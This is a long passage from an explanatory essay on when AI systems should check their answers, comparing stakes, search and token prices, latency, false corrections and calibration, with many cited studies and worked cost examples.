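The assistant knows most about the stakes when it takes the action itself. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, asks for extra care with tool calls whose effects are difficult or impossible to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file. A deployer can turn this into a firm rule, with no need to guess the user's plans, by listing such tools and blocking each call until the assistant has checked the facts behind it.

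The assistant knows much less about who will read or review its answer. OpenAI acknowledges that when another company builds a product on its models, the assistant cannot tell whether there is a separate end user, or what that person sees and does. The company that built the product usually knows, and can tell the assistant, for example, that a pharmacist reviews every answer.

A mistake in an answer can harm its readers more than the person who requested it. Suppose a housing charity asks for a leaflet about recovering deposits, and the assistant includes a wrong deadline. If 2,000 tenants read the leaflet and 1% of them lose $500 each by relying on that deadline, the mistake costs tenants $10,000, while the employee who requested the leaflet loses nothing.

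The assistant can also ask the user a question such as "Is this for a real child?", which takes a few seconds to answer and removes most of the doubt about the paracetamol. But asking may make users more likely to miss mistakes, since people in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues noticed fewer mistakes in the parts of a plan that the assistant had asked them about.

If asking isn't possible, the deployer can average over the possibilities. Suppose that 1 in 100 people who mention a novel will give the dose to a child, and that a wrong dose would do $10,000 of harm. The novelist's question then has stakes of about $100, still far above $0.70.

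### Sorting questions by topic

A simpler approach is to treat whole topics, such as health and law, as high-stakes. Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *WILDSEEK*, give an idea of how many questions this would cover. They labelled 3,077 requests for information from real chatbot conversations by hand, trained classifiers on them, and ran the classifiers over more than 1.8 million messages in English.

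About 40% of the messages were requests for information, and 37% of those touched on domains that the researchers consider high-risk or sensitive. A deployer that checked every answer in those domains would check about 15% of messages. The largest of these domains was moral values and religion, with 10.1% of requests for information, followed by health with 9.1% and economic and financial questions with 7.4%. Law, which includes Ben's question, accounted for about 2.3%.

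The labels group together questions with very different stakes. The health examples include "Foods high in protein" and a question about whether someone allergic to azithromycin, an antibiotic, can take amoxicillin. The law examples include a question about the first child labour law. Under moral values and religion, a user asked whether a courthouse wedding makes a later ceremony less special.

Labels like these also miss serious requests. Ceron and colleagues assigned domains only to requests for information and put writing and coding in separate categories. A request to draft Ben's whole claim, including the deadline, would therefore not get a legal label, even though his question about the deadline would.

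Still, a crude label may be good enough when checks are cheap. Suppose a mistake would cost $2,000 on 50 of 1,000 health questions and 10 cents on the other 950. With the error and detection rates from the first example, checking all 1,000 costs $50 and prevents about $7,100 in losses. Checking just the 50 serious questions would reduce the cost of checking by only $47.50.

If each check instead costs $20 of a pharmacist's time and is no more accurate, checking every question costs $20,000 and is a waste, while checking only the serious ones costs $1,000 and is well worth it. The deployer therefore needs more precise estimates of the stakes when checks are expensive. When checks are cheap, the bigger danger is that a serious question goes unlabeled.

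Identifying a serious question doesn't guarantee a better answer. Ceron and colleagues compared three models with and without web search on questions with factual answers, and scored the responses for factuality from 0 to 1.

| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.890 | 0.896 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.867 | 0.916 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.878 | 0.852 |

Only Gemini's improvement was statistically significant. The experiment did not isolate the effect of checking, because a model with a search tool may search before it has an answer to check. The scores also came from an automated fact-checker that relies on a language model, so small differences may mean little. Even so, a deployer shouldn't assume that a search tool makes a model's answers to serious questions more reliable.

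About 60% of the requests for information called for judgement, comparison or advice rather than a single fact. Where the researchers thought a response needed a caveat or a referral to a professional, models left it out in 21% of responses to these questions, compared with 7% for factual ones.

### Whether models respond to stakes

A deployer might instead tell the model how serious a mistake would be and let it decide when to check. No experiment seems to have tested this directly by varying the stakes and counting checks. *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (2026) comes close by comparing models under low, medium and high stakes. However, it measures how they divide tasks between people and AI, and how much they reason beforehand, which is at most a second look at their own decision.

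Several experiments have varied the penalty for a wrong answer and counted how often models abstain. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave models one point for a right answer, none for abstaining and a penalty of λ points for a wrong answer. (This is a different team from the one that built AMV-Guard.) If c is the model's confidence that it is right, answering beats abstaining when

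c − (1 − c) × λ > 0, or c > λ / (1 + λ)

A model should answer if it is more than 50% confident when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point, but only if it is more than 99% confident when the penalty is 100 points.

The models barely reacted to the penalties. Even on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of extremely hard questions, they answered nearly every question at penalties of up to 100. When the penalty was 10 or more, GPT-5 mini's decisions matched its stated confidence only 26% of the time. Telling models to base their decisions on their confidence made almost no difference.

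In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) found much the same with 11 leading models on school arithmetic, medical exams and graduate-level science. With penalties from 1 to 100, the models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions, while more than 10% of their answers were wrong.

When models do abstain more, the wording of the prompt may be the reason. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, told 12 versions of four small open models to answer only if they were at least 75% likely to be right. They abstained on 20% of questions. Adding "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the required probability from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it.

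Poor self-knowledge can't fully explain this. In another test, Moon told the models how likely a proposed answer was to be correct, so they only had to compare two percentages. The models scored 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the required probability and 1 means following it exactly.

A user's manner can have a larger effect. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) studied models that answer from search results. When the evidence was neutral, an insistent user raised abstention by 41 percentage points for gpt-oss and 21 for Qwen3.5, but hardly changed it for Gemma. Insistence may not be the whole cause, because the user also asked the model to confirm a claim, and a model that couldn't confirm it may have said it couldn't answer. If a deployer leaves the decision to the model, forceful users could still get more caution than people like Ben.

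These results measure whether models abstain, not whether they check, and a model that is reluctant to leave a question unanswered may be quite willing to search. The models were also small or date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Moon notes that four leading models in an earlier study abstained more as the required probability rose, although at 75% and 90% they still scored worse than if they had always abstained.

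Training a model with a penalty for wrong answers can make it abstain more and err less. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model on competition mathematics with different penalties. Without a penalty, 11.4% of its responses were wrong and it almost never abstained. With a penalty of 10, only 2.75% were wrong, but it abstained on 34% of problems. Each penalty produced a separate model. A single model that received the penalty in its prompt adjusted only weakly. With this method, a deployer would therefore need one model for low-stakes questions, such as film recommendations, and another for high-stakes ones, such as tribunal deadlines.

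The rule is easier to apply outside the model. Wang, Zhou and colleagues used a formula to decide whether to send each answer, based on the model's reported confidence. At high penalties, this raised GPT-5 mini's penalty-adjusted score on the hard questions from −0.54 to −0.09. The other nine models improved too, but all ten still scored below zero, the score for always abstaining. The formula could not do better because the models' reported confidence was too inflated.

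Using past results to correct the model's confidence helps only if those results come from similar questions. When Moon set the correction using one collection of trivia questions and applied it to another, the correction did worse at the 75% level than offering "I abstain" as a reply. A deployer can let the model suggest values for p and L, but should test those values on its own kinds of questions and do the final calculation in ordinary code.

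### What developers tell their models

The *Model Spec* defines the impact of an error as "the potential consequences to the user from relying on a wrong answer". This is close to L, but it leaves out losses to other people. The *Model Spec* says that high-stakes situations "require heightened caution and more explicit expressions of uncertainty". It also asks models to use reasoning and tools to improve their confidence "when appropriate", but this passage doesn't tie the use of tools to the stakes. An assistant could follow this guidance by telling Ben that the date might be wrong, without looking up the rule.

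Those quotations come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI revised the document on 18 August 2026 and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026).

OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* gives more specific advice, written for companies using an older model. It includes a "high-risk self-check" for answers on legal, financial, compliance and safety-sensitive topics. The model rereads its answer for unstated assumptions, unsupported figures and overconfident wording, then softens or qualifies what it finds. The guide also recommends verification steps that depend on the action the assistant is about to take rather than the topic, and these cover orders, billing and changes to computer infrastructure.

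Anthropic also relies on topic. Its system prompt for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July 2026, gives Claude standing instructions at the start of each conversation (*Invites système de Claude Opus 5*, 2026, the French edition of Anthropic's system prompt page). On legal and financial questions, Anthropic tells Claude to give people facts instead of confident recommendations and to mention that it isn't a lawyer or financial adviser. If Claude isn't certain that something it recalls is true, it should say so and suggest turning on web search. The prompt has no rule about checking claims with serious consequences.

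That gap is weak evidence about how Claude behaves. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the published version applies to some chats with web search turned off. When the programmer Simon Willison asked Claude about an instruction missing from the published text, Claude replied that the core prompt is followed by separate blocks, including guidelines for web search. If Anthropic has a rule about checking consequential claims, it could be in those blocks.

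### Double-checking in hospitals

Hospitals have long used a policy based on stakes. Many require two nurses to check certain high-risk medicines before giving them to a patient, while one nurse is enough for the rest. The requirement depends on the drug named on the label, so nobody has to estimate the stakes for each patient.

The evidence that a second nurse's check prevents errors is thin. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that error rates are lower with two checkers than with one. In most of the review's comparisons, it was unclear whether the second nurse had checked independently, so the review doesn't show that independent checks fail.

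Independence matters because a second nurse can check a dose in very different ways under the same rule. She might read the prescription and calculate the dose herself, or her colleague might hold up the syringe and say "five milligrams, yes?", which invites her to agree. According to *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of research on how well nurses follow these procedures, a record of a double-check doesn't show that it was independent. Nurses skip or shorten checks because of interruptions, heavy workloads and a lack of available colleagues, and also when they see little risk.

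*Opioid Room of Horrors* describes a simulation in which hospital staff had to find planted errors and give an opioid safely. The typical participant completed one of the seven steps in the double-check. The most common step was checking the dose, which just under half did. Only 55% noticed that the drug was the wrong strength or form.

*Medical error in neonatal units* reports a survey of 89 Italian units. Units that double-checked the preparation of only high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors compared with units that double-checked every drug. It is hard to attribute this difference to the checks, because units with no double-check were not clearly worse than those that checked everything. The units reported their own errors, and the analysis did not adjust for other differences between them. Some may have limited checks to high-risk drugs because they already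 had problems, or may record mistakes more carefully.

An assistant would be making the same kind of empty check as the nurse with the syringe if it searched for "tribunal deadline 23 March" to confirm Ben's date, because including the date in the search invites agreement. It would do better to give the question and the legislation, without the draft, to a fresh copy of the model and then compare the two dates.

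In software, unlike on a busy ward, the deployer can require and log every step. But the deployer should also measure how many real errors the checks correct, because a complete log, like a nurse's signature, could hide checks that were done poorly.

### Exaggeration, privacy and unequal effort

Once users learn that serious questions get more effort, some will claim that every question is serious. Their claims then become weaker evidence, as objections do when users object to everything, so there is good reason to give them limited weight, especially before a check that takes a lot of effort. The deployer can still take the stakes into account by relying mainly on signs that are harder to fake, such as the tool the assistant is about to use. Specific details are also more useful than general claims of importance. Ben's dismissal date, unlike a statement such as "this is extremely important",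 shows that he has a real deadline and gives the assistant something to calculate with.

The privacy objection is stronger. To estimate what an answer is worth to Ben, a deployer could look at his earlier chats, his health and his savings. Ceron and colleagues warn that systems that adapt to users' vulnerability may profile people or assume too much about them from limited cues. A wrong guess could deprive a user of a check. Even a correct guess could reveal that the assistant had inferred something the user never told it.

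Most of the useful signs of what is at stake come from the request, the current conversation or the planned action, so they don't require a profile of the user. A deployer can use one standard value for all tribunal deadlines, whoever asks. A standard value also avoids the unfairness of measuring stakes by money alone, which would put a rich investor's $5,000 ahead of a tenant's $500 even if the tenant needs the $500 for rent. It is somewhat less accurate, but the missing details would almost never change the decision about whether to run a five-cent check on a tribunal deadline.

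The rule counts small losses as well as large ones. Someone who only asks about films and football may still feel shortchanged, because she pays the same subscription and wants correct answers too, and small losses could add up across millions of conversations if a deployer ignored them. With the first example's figures, though, the rule recommends a check for anything worth more than about $0.70 to her. Below that, she would pay more for the check than it was worth. When she asks about a dismissal or a child's medicine, she gets the same check as everyone else, without having to know that she should object.

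## What a check costs in money, time and new errors

The five-cent check in the earlier examples is close to the price of a short web search in late 2026. That fee is only part of c, which also includes the charge for the text the model reads and writes, the user's wait, and the use of computers that other users need. The false correction rate, e, is a separate problem. Each check adds c once, whatever the question is about, but the harm from making a right answer wrong grows with the stakes, and a larger budget does not reduce it.

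### The bill for one search

In November 2026, OpenAI's developer price list, *Flagship models*, and Anthropic's *Pricing* both listed web searches at $10 per 1,000, or one cent each. Google listed $14 per 1,000 in October, after a free allowance. All three also charge for tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads and writes.

If the assistant makes one search, reads 10,000 tokens of results and writes a 500-token verdict, the check costs between one and eleven cents at the November list prices. The results are roughly four web pages long, based on Anthropic's estimate of about 2,500 tokens for an average page.

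| Model | Search fee | Reading | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.0¢ | 8.0¢ | 2.0¢ | 11.0¢ |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.0¢ | 4.0¢ | 1.0¢ | 6.0¢ |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.0¢ | 2.0¢ | 0.5¢ | 3.5¢ |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1.0¢ | 2.0¢ | 0.5¢ | 3.5¢ |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.0¢ | 0.1¢ | 0.03¢ | 1.1¢ |

With the largest models, most of the money goes on reading the results. With Haiku, nearly all of it goes on the search.

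A check can easily cost more if the model reasons at length before giving its verdict, because developers charge for reasoning as output. Anthropic's documentation includes a sample request with one search in which Claude writes 6,039 tokens. At Opus 5.5 prices, that request would cost about 17 cents, 12 of them for output. A check with that much reasoning could cost just as much, even if the verdict were short.

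The model may also search more than once per check. In *Gemini 3.x Search Grounding*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one developer reports that fewer than 500 prompts produced well over 5,000 search requests. At Google's price, those searches cost more than 14 cents per prompt, not counting the charge for tokens. This is one person's account. A deployer can avoid a similar unexpected bill by limiting the number of searches per check.

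Anthropic also charges for the search results again with every later message in the conversation. If Anna asks five more questions, Opus 5.5 rereads the 10,000 tokens five times, for another 20 cents. Storing them in Anthropic's cache cuts the cost of each rereading to 0.2 cents. The deployer can instead run the check in a separate request and add only the verdict to the conversation.

Other kinds of check are cheaper. OpenAI charges $2.50 per 1,000 searches of a deployer's own files. Its smallest container for running code costs 3 cents for 20 minutes. Sessions billed by the minute have a five-minute minimum, so running code to count the days to Anna's deadline costs less than a cent, plus tokens.

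### Waiting

In *Search, Do not Guess* (2026), a small model that answered questions by searching took about 1.8 seconds per question, with an average of 1.72 searches. A version trained further took 3.1 seconds, with 2.47 searches. The number of searches was only one cause of delay, since a model nearly five times larger took 5.6 seconds with 2.84 searches, and one roughly nineteen times larger took 10.3 seconds with 3.02. These models searched to write answers rather than to check them, but checking a finished draft would add a similar lookup. They also used a local index, so a live web search could be slower. The examples below assume that a simple check takes five seconds.

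Researching and writing a long answer takes much longer than checking a single date. *MedProbeBench* (2026) gave models demanding tasks based on medical guidelines, and those with web search took 35 to 114 seconds per task. A "deep research" agent, which searches many times before writing a report, took about six minutes. These times include writing several thousand tokens.

*A Multimodal Manufacturing Safety Chatbot* (2025) points out that the time to produce a whole response overstates the delay users notice, because they start reading while the model is still writing. They can't do that if the assistant checks the whole response before sending it. Suppose a draft takes ten seconds to write and its first words would normally appear after one. If the assistant finishes the draft and then spends five seconds checking it, the user sees nothing for fifteen seconds, which is fourteen seconds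 longer than she would have waited without the check.

If she values her time at $20 an hour, those fourteen seconds cost about 8 cents, more than the check itself. In the first example, a five-cent check was worth making for any answer worth more than about $0.70. Including the wait raises that threshold to about $1.80, and a 100-second delay would raise it to about $8.60. The added cost is too small to affect whether to check a tribunal deadline, but it is enough to rule out checking most film recommendations.

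Checks also slow down other users. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, the average time to finish a job, including the wait, is the length of the job divided by the share of time that the server is idle. If the server is busy half the time, a job takes twice its own length on average. If checking every answer raises the load to 80%, a job takes five times its length, and even users whose questions needed no check wait longer. A large service can add computers or spread the work out, but both have drawbacks.

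Developers already charge more for faster responses. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges double the usual token price in fast mode and half the usual price for work submitted in batches, so the same tokens cost four times as much in fast mode as in a batch.

### Thinking harder is not checking

A deployer could try to avoid the cost of outside evidence by paying for the model to reason longer. Two studies from 2026 give some idea of how much this helps, though both concern reasoning inside the model rather than checks.

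In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026) asked GPT-5.5 for 20 scholarly references related to each of 1,000 papers, once at low reasoning effort and once at high, without a search tool. They looked for the references in four bibliographic databases and accepted a match only if the title and authors agreed closely enough.

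On average, 78.3% of references passed the lookup at low effort and 84.8% at high effort. The pass rate rose in every field, by 1.8 to 12.0 percentage points, and the references also had fewer errors in details such as the year. In a list of 20 references, a reader could find about one more at high effort, but about three would still fail the lookup.

Only about a third of the entries in each low-effort list both reappeared at high effort and passed the lookup, so the gain did not come mainly from correcting the same list. At high effort the model may have chosen better-known papers, which are easier to find in databases. A match also shows only that a paper exists, not that it is relevant.

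The study gives no cost for the extra effort. The median summary of the model's reasoning grew from 74 to 248 words, but the summaries leave out much of the reasoning and do not show how many tokens it took. They are also a poor guide to quality, because at a given level of effort, summaries that described more checking did not consistently come with more references that passed.

Mobini and colleagues scored the references by looking them up, and a deployer could run the same check on the model's list before the user sees it. More effort leaves about 15% of references unconfirmed and doesn't identify which ones, but a lookup does.

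The second study, *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), examined how four open models reasoned through mathematics problems. The researchers used GPT-5 to label each step, and counted a step as a "recheck" if the model was verifying an earlier result. About 85% to 95% of rechecks confirmed the earlier result.

A check can be worthwhile even if it confirms most of the answers it reviews. In the first example, a check on 1,000 drafts corrects 80, spoils 9 and confirms the other 91%, and it is still worth running for most questions. Whether rechecks are wasteful depends on how much accuracy is lost when they stop.

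Long and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence saying that the result needed no further checking whenever a model began a recheck. Stopping every recheck shortened the reasoning by 11% to 13% on average and lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 percentage points, depending on the model, because the few rechecks that found something were useful.

They then stopped only the rechecks that looked unnecessary. For each one, they found the 30 most similar cases in a collection of 10,000 past rechecks, and intervened if more than 80% of those had changed nothing. This shortened the reasoning by about 8% to 9% on average, and average accuracy moved by less than one point in either direction. (The abstract claims savings of up to 20.3%, but in the results that figure belongs to stopping every recheck. The best result for the selective method is 16.8%.)

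For one of the models, Qwen3-8B, the selective method saved about 975 tokens per problem. At Opus 5.5's output price, those tokens would cost about 2 cents, a third of the price of the web search in the table. A deployer whose model routinely rereads its work could therefore cut some of that rereading and spend the money on real checks. The results come only from math problems, though, which contain everything needed to find a mistake.

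### How a check spoils a right answer

Even if the assistant has correctly told Ben 13 March, checking could lead it to replace that date with a wrong one. It may open a page that is wrong, like the generated summary that Duane Morris found. It may open an accurate page that answers another question, such as how long one has to appeal against a tribunal's decision. Or it may find the right page and miscount the days. If the assistant then told Ben it had checked, he would have even less reason to doubt the wrong date.

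A search result that only looks relevant is probably more dangerous than one that is plainly irrelevant. *Search, Do not Guess* adds both kinds of misleading result to its tests. Plainly irrelevant text leads the program that summarises the results to report that it found nothing useful, but text that only looks relevant may lead it to make up wrong information.

In Tran's experiment, irrelevant sentences led models to abandon between 22% and 70% of their right answers. If one check in ten turned up such sentences, e would be between 2.2% and 7% from this cause alone, rather than the 1% assumed so far. With 6% of answers wrong and the usual detection rate, the five-cent check is worth making when the stakes are above $1.30 if e is 1%, and above about $1.80 if e is 2.2%. If e is 7%, the check does more harm than good at any stakes.

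Those were small open models, and leading ones are probably better at ignoring a page that doesn't settle the question. But more evidence doesn't help every model. Gupta, Kharatmol and colleagues (2026), in *Orbit AI*, asked two models questions about an invented workplace. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answered 60% of the 80 main questions correctly with only documents, and 86% when it could also search tasks and chat messages. Llama 3.2, a much smaller model, barely improved overall. It did slightly worse on questions that needed only one source and on those the workplace records couldn't answer, but each decline was about one question and may be chance. Ceron and colleagues also found no significant gain from search for two of their three models.

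The assistant can also go wrong by treating a failed search as proof that a paper doesn't exist. Mobini and colleagues warn against this, and they left 12.4% of the low-effort references unresolved. The databases returned candidates for nearly all of these references, but none was close enough to count as a match. An assistant that deleted every reference it couldn't match would delete some real ones.

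A check should allow three outcomes: the source supports the answer, contradicts it, or doesn't settle it. The assistant should change the answer only if the source contradicts it, and should be able to point to the passage that does. Before changing anything important, it can consult a second source.

### Cheaper checks

The simplest way to save money is to check less of the answer. The assistant might give Ben a date, an explanation of conciliation, the name of a form and two tips on evidence. Checking all five claims with separate searches on Opus 5.5 would cost 30 cents, while checking only the date would cost 6. Checking fewer claims also lowers the risk of new errors. If each check has a 1% chance of making a correct claim wrong, five checks have nearly a 5% chance of doing so at least once. But the assistant has to pick the right claim and check anything it depends on. The date, for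 example, depends on when the three months begin as well as on counting the days correctly.

A cheaper model can do the reading. Haiku 5.5 saves about 5 cents per check compared with Opus 5.5, but it may miss more errors. When 10% of answers are wrong and the stakes are $10, each percentage point of detection rate is worth 1 cent per check. The cheaper model is worth using if its detection rate is no more than about 5 points lower and it turns no more right answers into wrong ones. When the stakes are $800, each point is worth 80 cents, so losing even one point outweighs the 5-cent saving.

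The choice of search provider also matters, but price is a poor guide to it. *Latency-Quality Routing for Functionally Equivalent Tools in LLM Agents* (2026) compared Tavily, Brave and DuckDuckGo on 200 general-knowledge questions and found that they differed in cost, speed and success. All three did equally well on many questions. On the rest, each was sometimes the best, with no clear pattern by type of question. A deployer can test whether the cheapest provider is good enough for its own questions.

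Running searches in parallel saves time but not money. Three five-second searches take about five seconds together instead of fifteen, and the deployer pays for all three even if the first would have been enough. In the earlier example with a very reliable assistant, a second check ran only when the first disagreed with the draft, so the average cost was about $0.051. Running both every time would cost $0.10 and raise the break-even stakes from about $8 to about $16.

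The assistant can also search while the model is still writing. If a draft takes ten seconds and the search takes five, the evidence is ready before the draft is, and the check adds only the time needed to compare them. The search query also can't include the draft's date, so it doesn't steer the results toward that date. However, the deployer must decide whether to check from the question alone.

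Reusing results saves the most when many people ask about the same thing. Anna and Ben, for example, need the same rule applied to different dates. Suppose 100 people ask about tribunal deadlines within an hour. Separate searches on Opus 5.5 would cost $6.00. If the deployer instead searches once and keeps the pages in Anthropic's cache, storing them costs 8 cents, each later reading costs 0.2 cents, and each verdict still costs a cent. The total is about $1.29.

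A deployer can also keep its own copy of the sources. In *As We May Search* (2026), one method of searching a stored collection on an Apple computer took 11 to 25 milliseconds, while a single call to a remote model took 2.76 seconds. Finding the rule in a local copy would therefore take almost no time, and the user would wait mainly for the model to read it.

Stored results can go out of date, so each needs an expiry date, after which the assistant checks again. A mistake in a stored rule also reaches everyone who asks about it, instead of one person. But reuse makes a much better check affordable. If a lawyer charges $20 to confirm a rule and 1,000 people use the result, the check costs 2 cents per person.

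### Sending the answer first

The assistant can avoid the wait by sending its draft immediately, then checking it and correcting it if necessary. This can also be cheaper, because the check is no longer urgent. OpenAI discounts tokens on some models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, by 30% if it has two hours to complete a request and by 40% if it has eight. Anthropic's half-price batches would cut the token cost of the Opus 5.5 check from 5 cents to 2.5 cents. The search fee would be extra.

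The drawback is that a correction helps only if the user receives it before she acts. Let a be the chance that she does. A false correction harms her only in the same circumstances, so the check is now worth a × L × [p×d − (1−p)×e], less its cost. In the first example the bracket is 0.071. If waiting would cost the user 8 cents and the check costs the same either way, sending first is better when

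(1 − a) × 0.071 × L < $0.08

If half of corrections arrive in time, making people wait for the check is worthwhile only when the stakes are above about $2.25. That threshold rises to about $11 if 90% arrive in time, and to about $113 if 99% do. When people act on answers faster, fewer corrections reach them in time, so waiting is worthwhile at lower stakes.

A father with a feverish child may give the dose within a minute of reading it, so a correction two hours later would come too late. A programmer may run a command as soon as she reads it. Ben's real deadline was more than a week after he asked, so even an eight-hour check would have been fast enough if the assistant could still reach him. But he had closed the chat, so *a* is close to zero however quick the check.

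A correction may also fail to reach everyone who gets the wrong answer. If the housing charity has already printed the wrong deadline in its leaflet, telling the employee the right one does not inform the 2,000 tenants.

A deployer can hold back only the risky part of an answer until it has been checked. The assistant could start explaining to Ben how conciliation affects the time limit, say that it is confirming the date, and add the date a few seconds later. He would have something to read while he waited, and would see the wrong date, 23 March, only if the check missed it.

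## Deciding to check before anyone objects

An assistant that looks up the rule before giving Ben a date needs a reason to check before he can object. Routine checking can't rely on the user's objection, as challenge-triggered checking does, so the deployer needs another way to detect likely errors. It can use the model's confidence, disagreement between repeated answers, gaps in the evidence, and features of the question, such as how recent the facts are.

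### Signs of a wrong answer

A model's confidence is the probability it gives that its answer is right. The deployer can ask the model for this probability as a percentage, but the raw number may be badly wrong. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, how confident it was in its answers to questions about little-known facts. Its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 62 percentage points. After they used earlier questions to fit a correction, the average gap was about 3 points.

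The correction makes confidence accurate on average, but it doesn't identify which confident answers are wrong. If the model gives 20 tribunal dates at 95% confidence and only Ben's is wrong, the 95% is accurate, but Ben's date has the same confidence as the other 19.

The deployer can instead ask the same question several times and compare the answers. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, measure disagreement with entropy:

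H = −Σ<sub>y</sub> p(y) × log<sub>2</sub> p(y)

Here p(y) is the share of replies that give the answer y. If seven of ten replies say 23 March and three say 13 March, H is 0.88. If all ten say 23 March, H is 0. Zeng and colleagues collected 1,024 replies to each problem in a set of mathematics problems and found that disagreement generally fell as accuracy rose. But a model that has learned the wrong rule can give the same wrong date every time. In Tran's experiment, asking again in a new chat corrected none of the model's 81 errors.

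A gap in the evidence is visible when an answer depends on something the assistant hasn't seen. Bronder's rule detects one kind of gap, a missing value that could change the answer. A deployer can also use the record to find drafts that state a legal rule when the assistant opened no source. This check doesn't rely on the model's self-assessment, but it flags everything the model answers from memory, including the many things it reliably gets right. It also misses cases where the assistant opened a page that was wrong or out of date.

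A question about recent events is itself a reason to search, because the facts may be newer than the model's training data. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) tested five commercial products on 200 questions about news from two days in November 2025 and 200 about well-known facts. One news question asked which precious metal had fallen by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi on 18 November. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90% of the news questions and only 1% of the others.

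Some of this apparent good judgement came from the wording of the questions. More than half of the news questions contained a cue such as a year or the word "recent", compared with one of the 200 questions about well-known facts. The two models searched on 98% to 99% of the news questions with a cue and 77% to 82% of those without one. Mistral Small searched on 34% and 2%, respectively. A question about notice periods may contain no such cue even if the law changed last month.

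Mistral Small also left questions unanswered that it could have answered by searching. It didn't search on 152 news questions, and on 90 of those it chose "Not enough information to answer". When it did search, it was right 38 times out of 39. A deployer could run a search automatically whenever the model chooses "Not enough information to answer".

The study was small and had faults, which the paper reports. The products received different prompts, the search records were useless for Gemini 2.5 Flash and doubtful for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and all five models date from 2025 or earlier.

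The four signs also differ in cost and in when they are available. Features of the question are available before the draft, so a search can run while the model writes. Checking the record of tool calls for gaps costs almost nothing, and asking for a percentage takes a few tokens. Repeated answers cost the most. At the prices given earlier, nine extra answers of 500 tokens each from Claude Opus 5.5 cost about 9 cents, more than the 6-cent search they are meant to avoid.

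Ben's date could pass all four tests. The model might state it confidently and repeat it every time. Ben supplied every date it needed, and he was asking about a settled rule rather than the news. (The word "November" in his question might set off a search, but only by luck.)

The stakes are the better reason to check his answer. Even if the reassuring signs lower the error probability to 3%, a five-cent check saves about $11 when the stakes are $800, given the detection and false correction rates used so far. Confidence is useful for deciding which ordinary questions to leave unchecked, but the assistant should still check a serious one unless the deployer has evidence that errors of that kind are rare.

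### Need, utility and affordability

A model may also use its tools badly even when there are signs that an answer needs checking. To measure this, *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) divides the decision to call a tool into three parts. Need is whether the model would fail without the tool. Utility is how much the tool improves or worsens the answer. Affordability is whether the improvement is worth its cost.

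In the rule for a single check, need corresponds to the error probability, p, and utility to the bracketed term, p×d − (1−p)×e. Affordability corresponds to whether the stakes multiplied by that term exceed c. Need limits utility because a tool can't improve a perfect answer, though it can make one worse. Need is also easier to predict because it depends only on the model and the question, while utility depends on what the tool will return and what the model will do with it.

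Wu and colleagues asked seven models to describe 500 entities mentioned in real ChatGPT conversations. Each model answered once without web search, once with a required search, and once when it could choose whether to search. Another model then scored the facts from 0 to 1. As in most research on tool calls, the models searched before drafting an answer, so this was ordinary tool use rather than checking. But deciding whether to search takes the same kind of judgment as deciding whether to check, since in both cases the model must judge whether outside evidence is worth getting.

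The table shows five of the models. The percentages are the share of questions on which the model searched.

| Model | Never search | Always search | Model decides | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.85 (59%) |
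| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |

Mistral Small never searched, although searching would have helped it a lot. Llama and Gemma searched on nearly every question. GPT-5.5 searched about as often as it should have but gained nothing, so it must have searched on many of the wrong questions.

The last column gives the result of choosing the better of two answers after seeing both scores, so no real policy could reach it. GPT-5.5 also ran at a setting that makes its answers vary between attempts, so part of its gap between 0.85 and 0.94 is due to luck rather than poor judgement.

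GPT-OSS-120B answered 350 of the 500 questions poorly or only partly well from memory, and searching improved 44% of those answers. It answered the other 150 well, and searching made 32% of those answers worse, though most fell only to the middle band of scores. Some of that decline may be noise in the scoring, which can only move an answer down if it starts in the top band.

Zeng and colleagues found something similar when they tested six leading models from 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, on school arithmetic. Giving the models tools lowered their average accuracy from 93% to 86% on problems they usually solved unaided, and raised it from 16% to 46% on problems they usually failed. Because the researchers sorted the problems by the models' unaided scores, chance alone would cause some drop in the first group and some rise in the second, but probably not a rise of 30 points.

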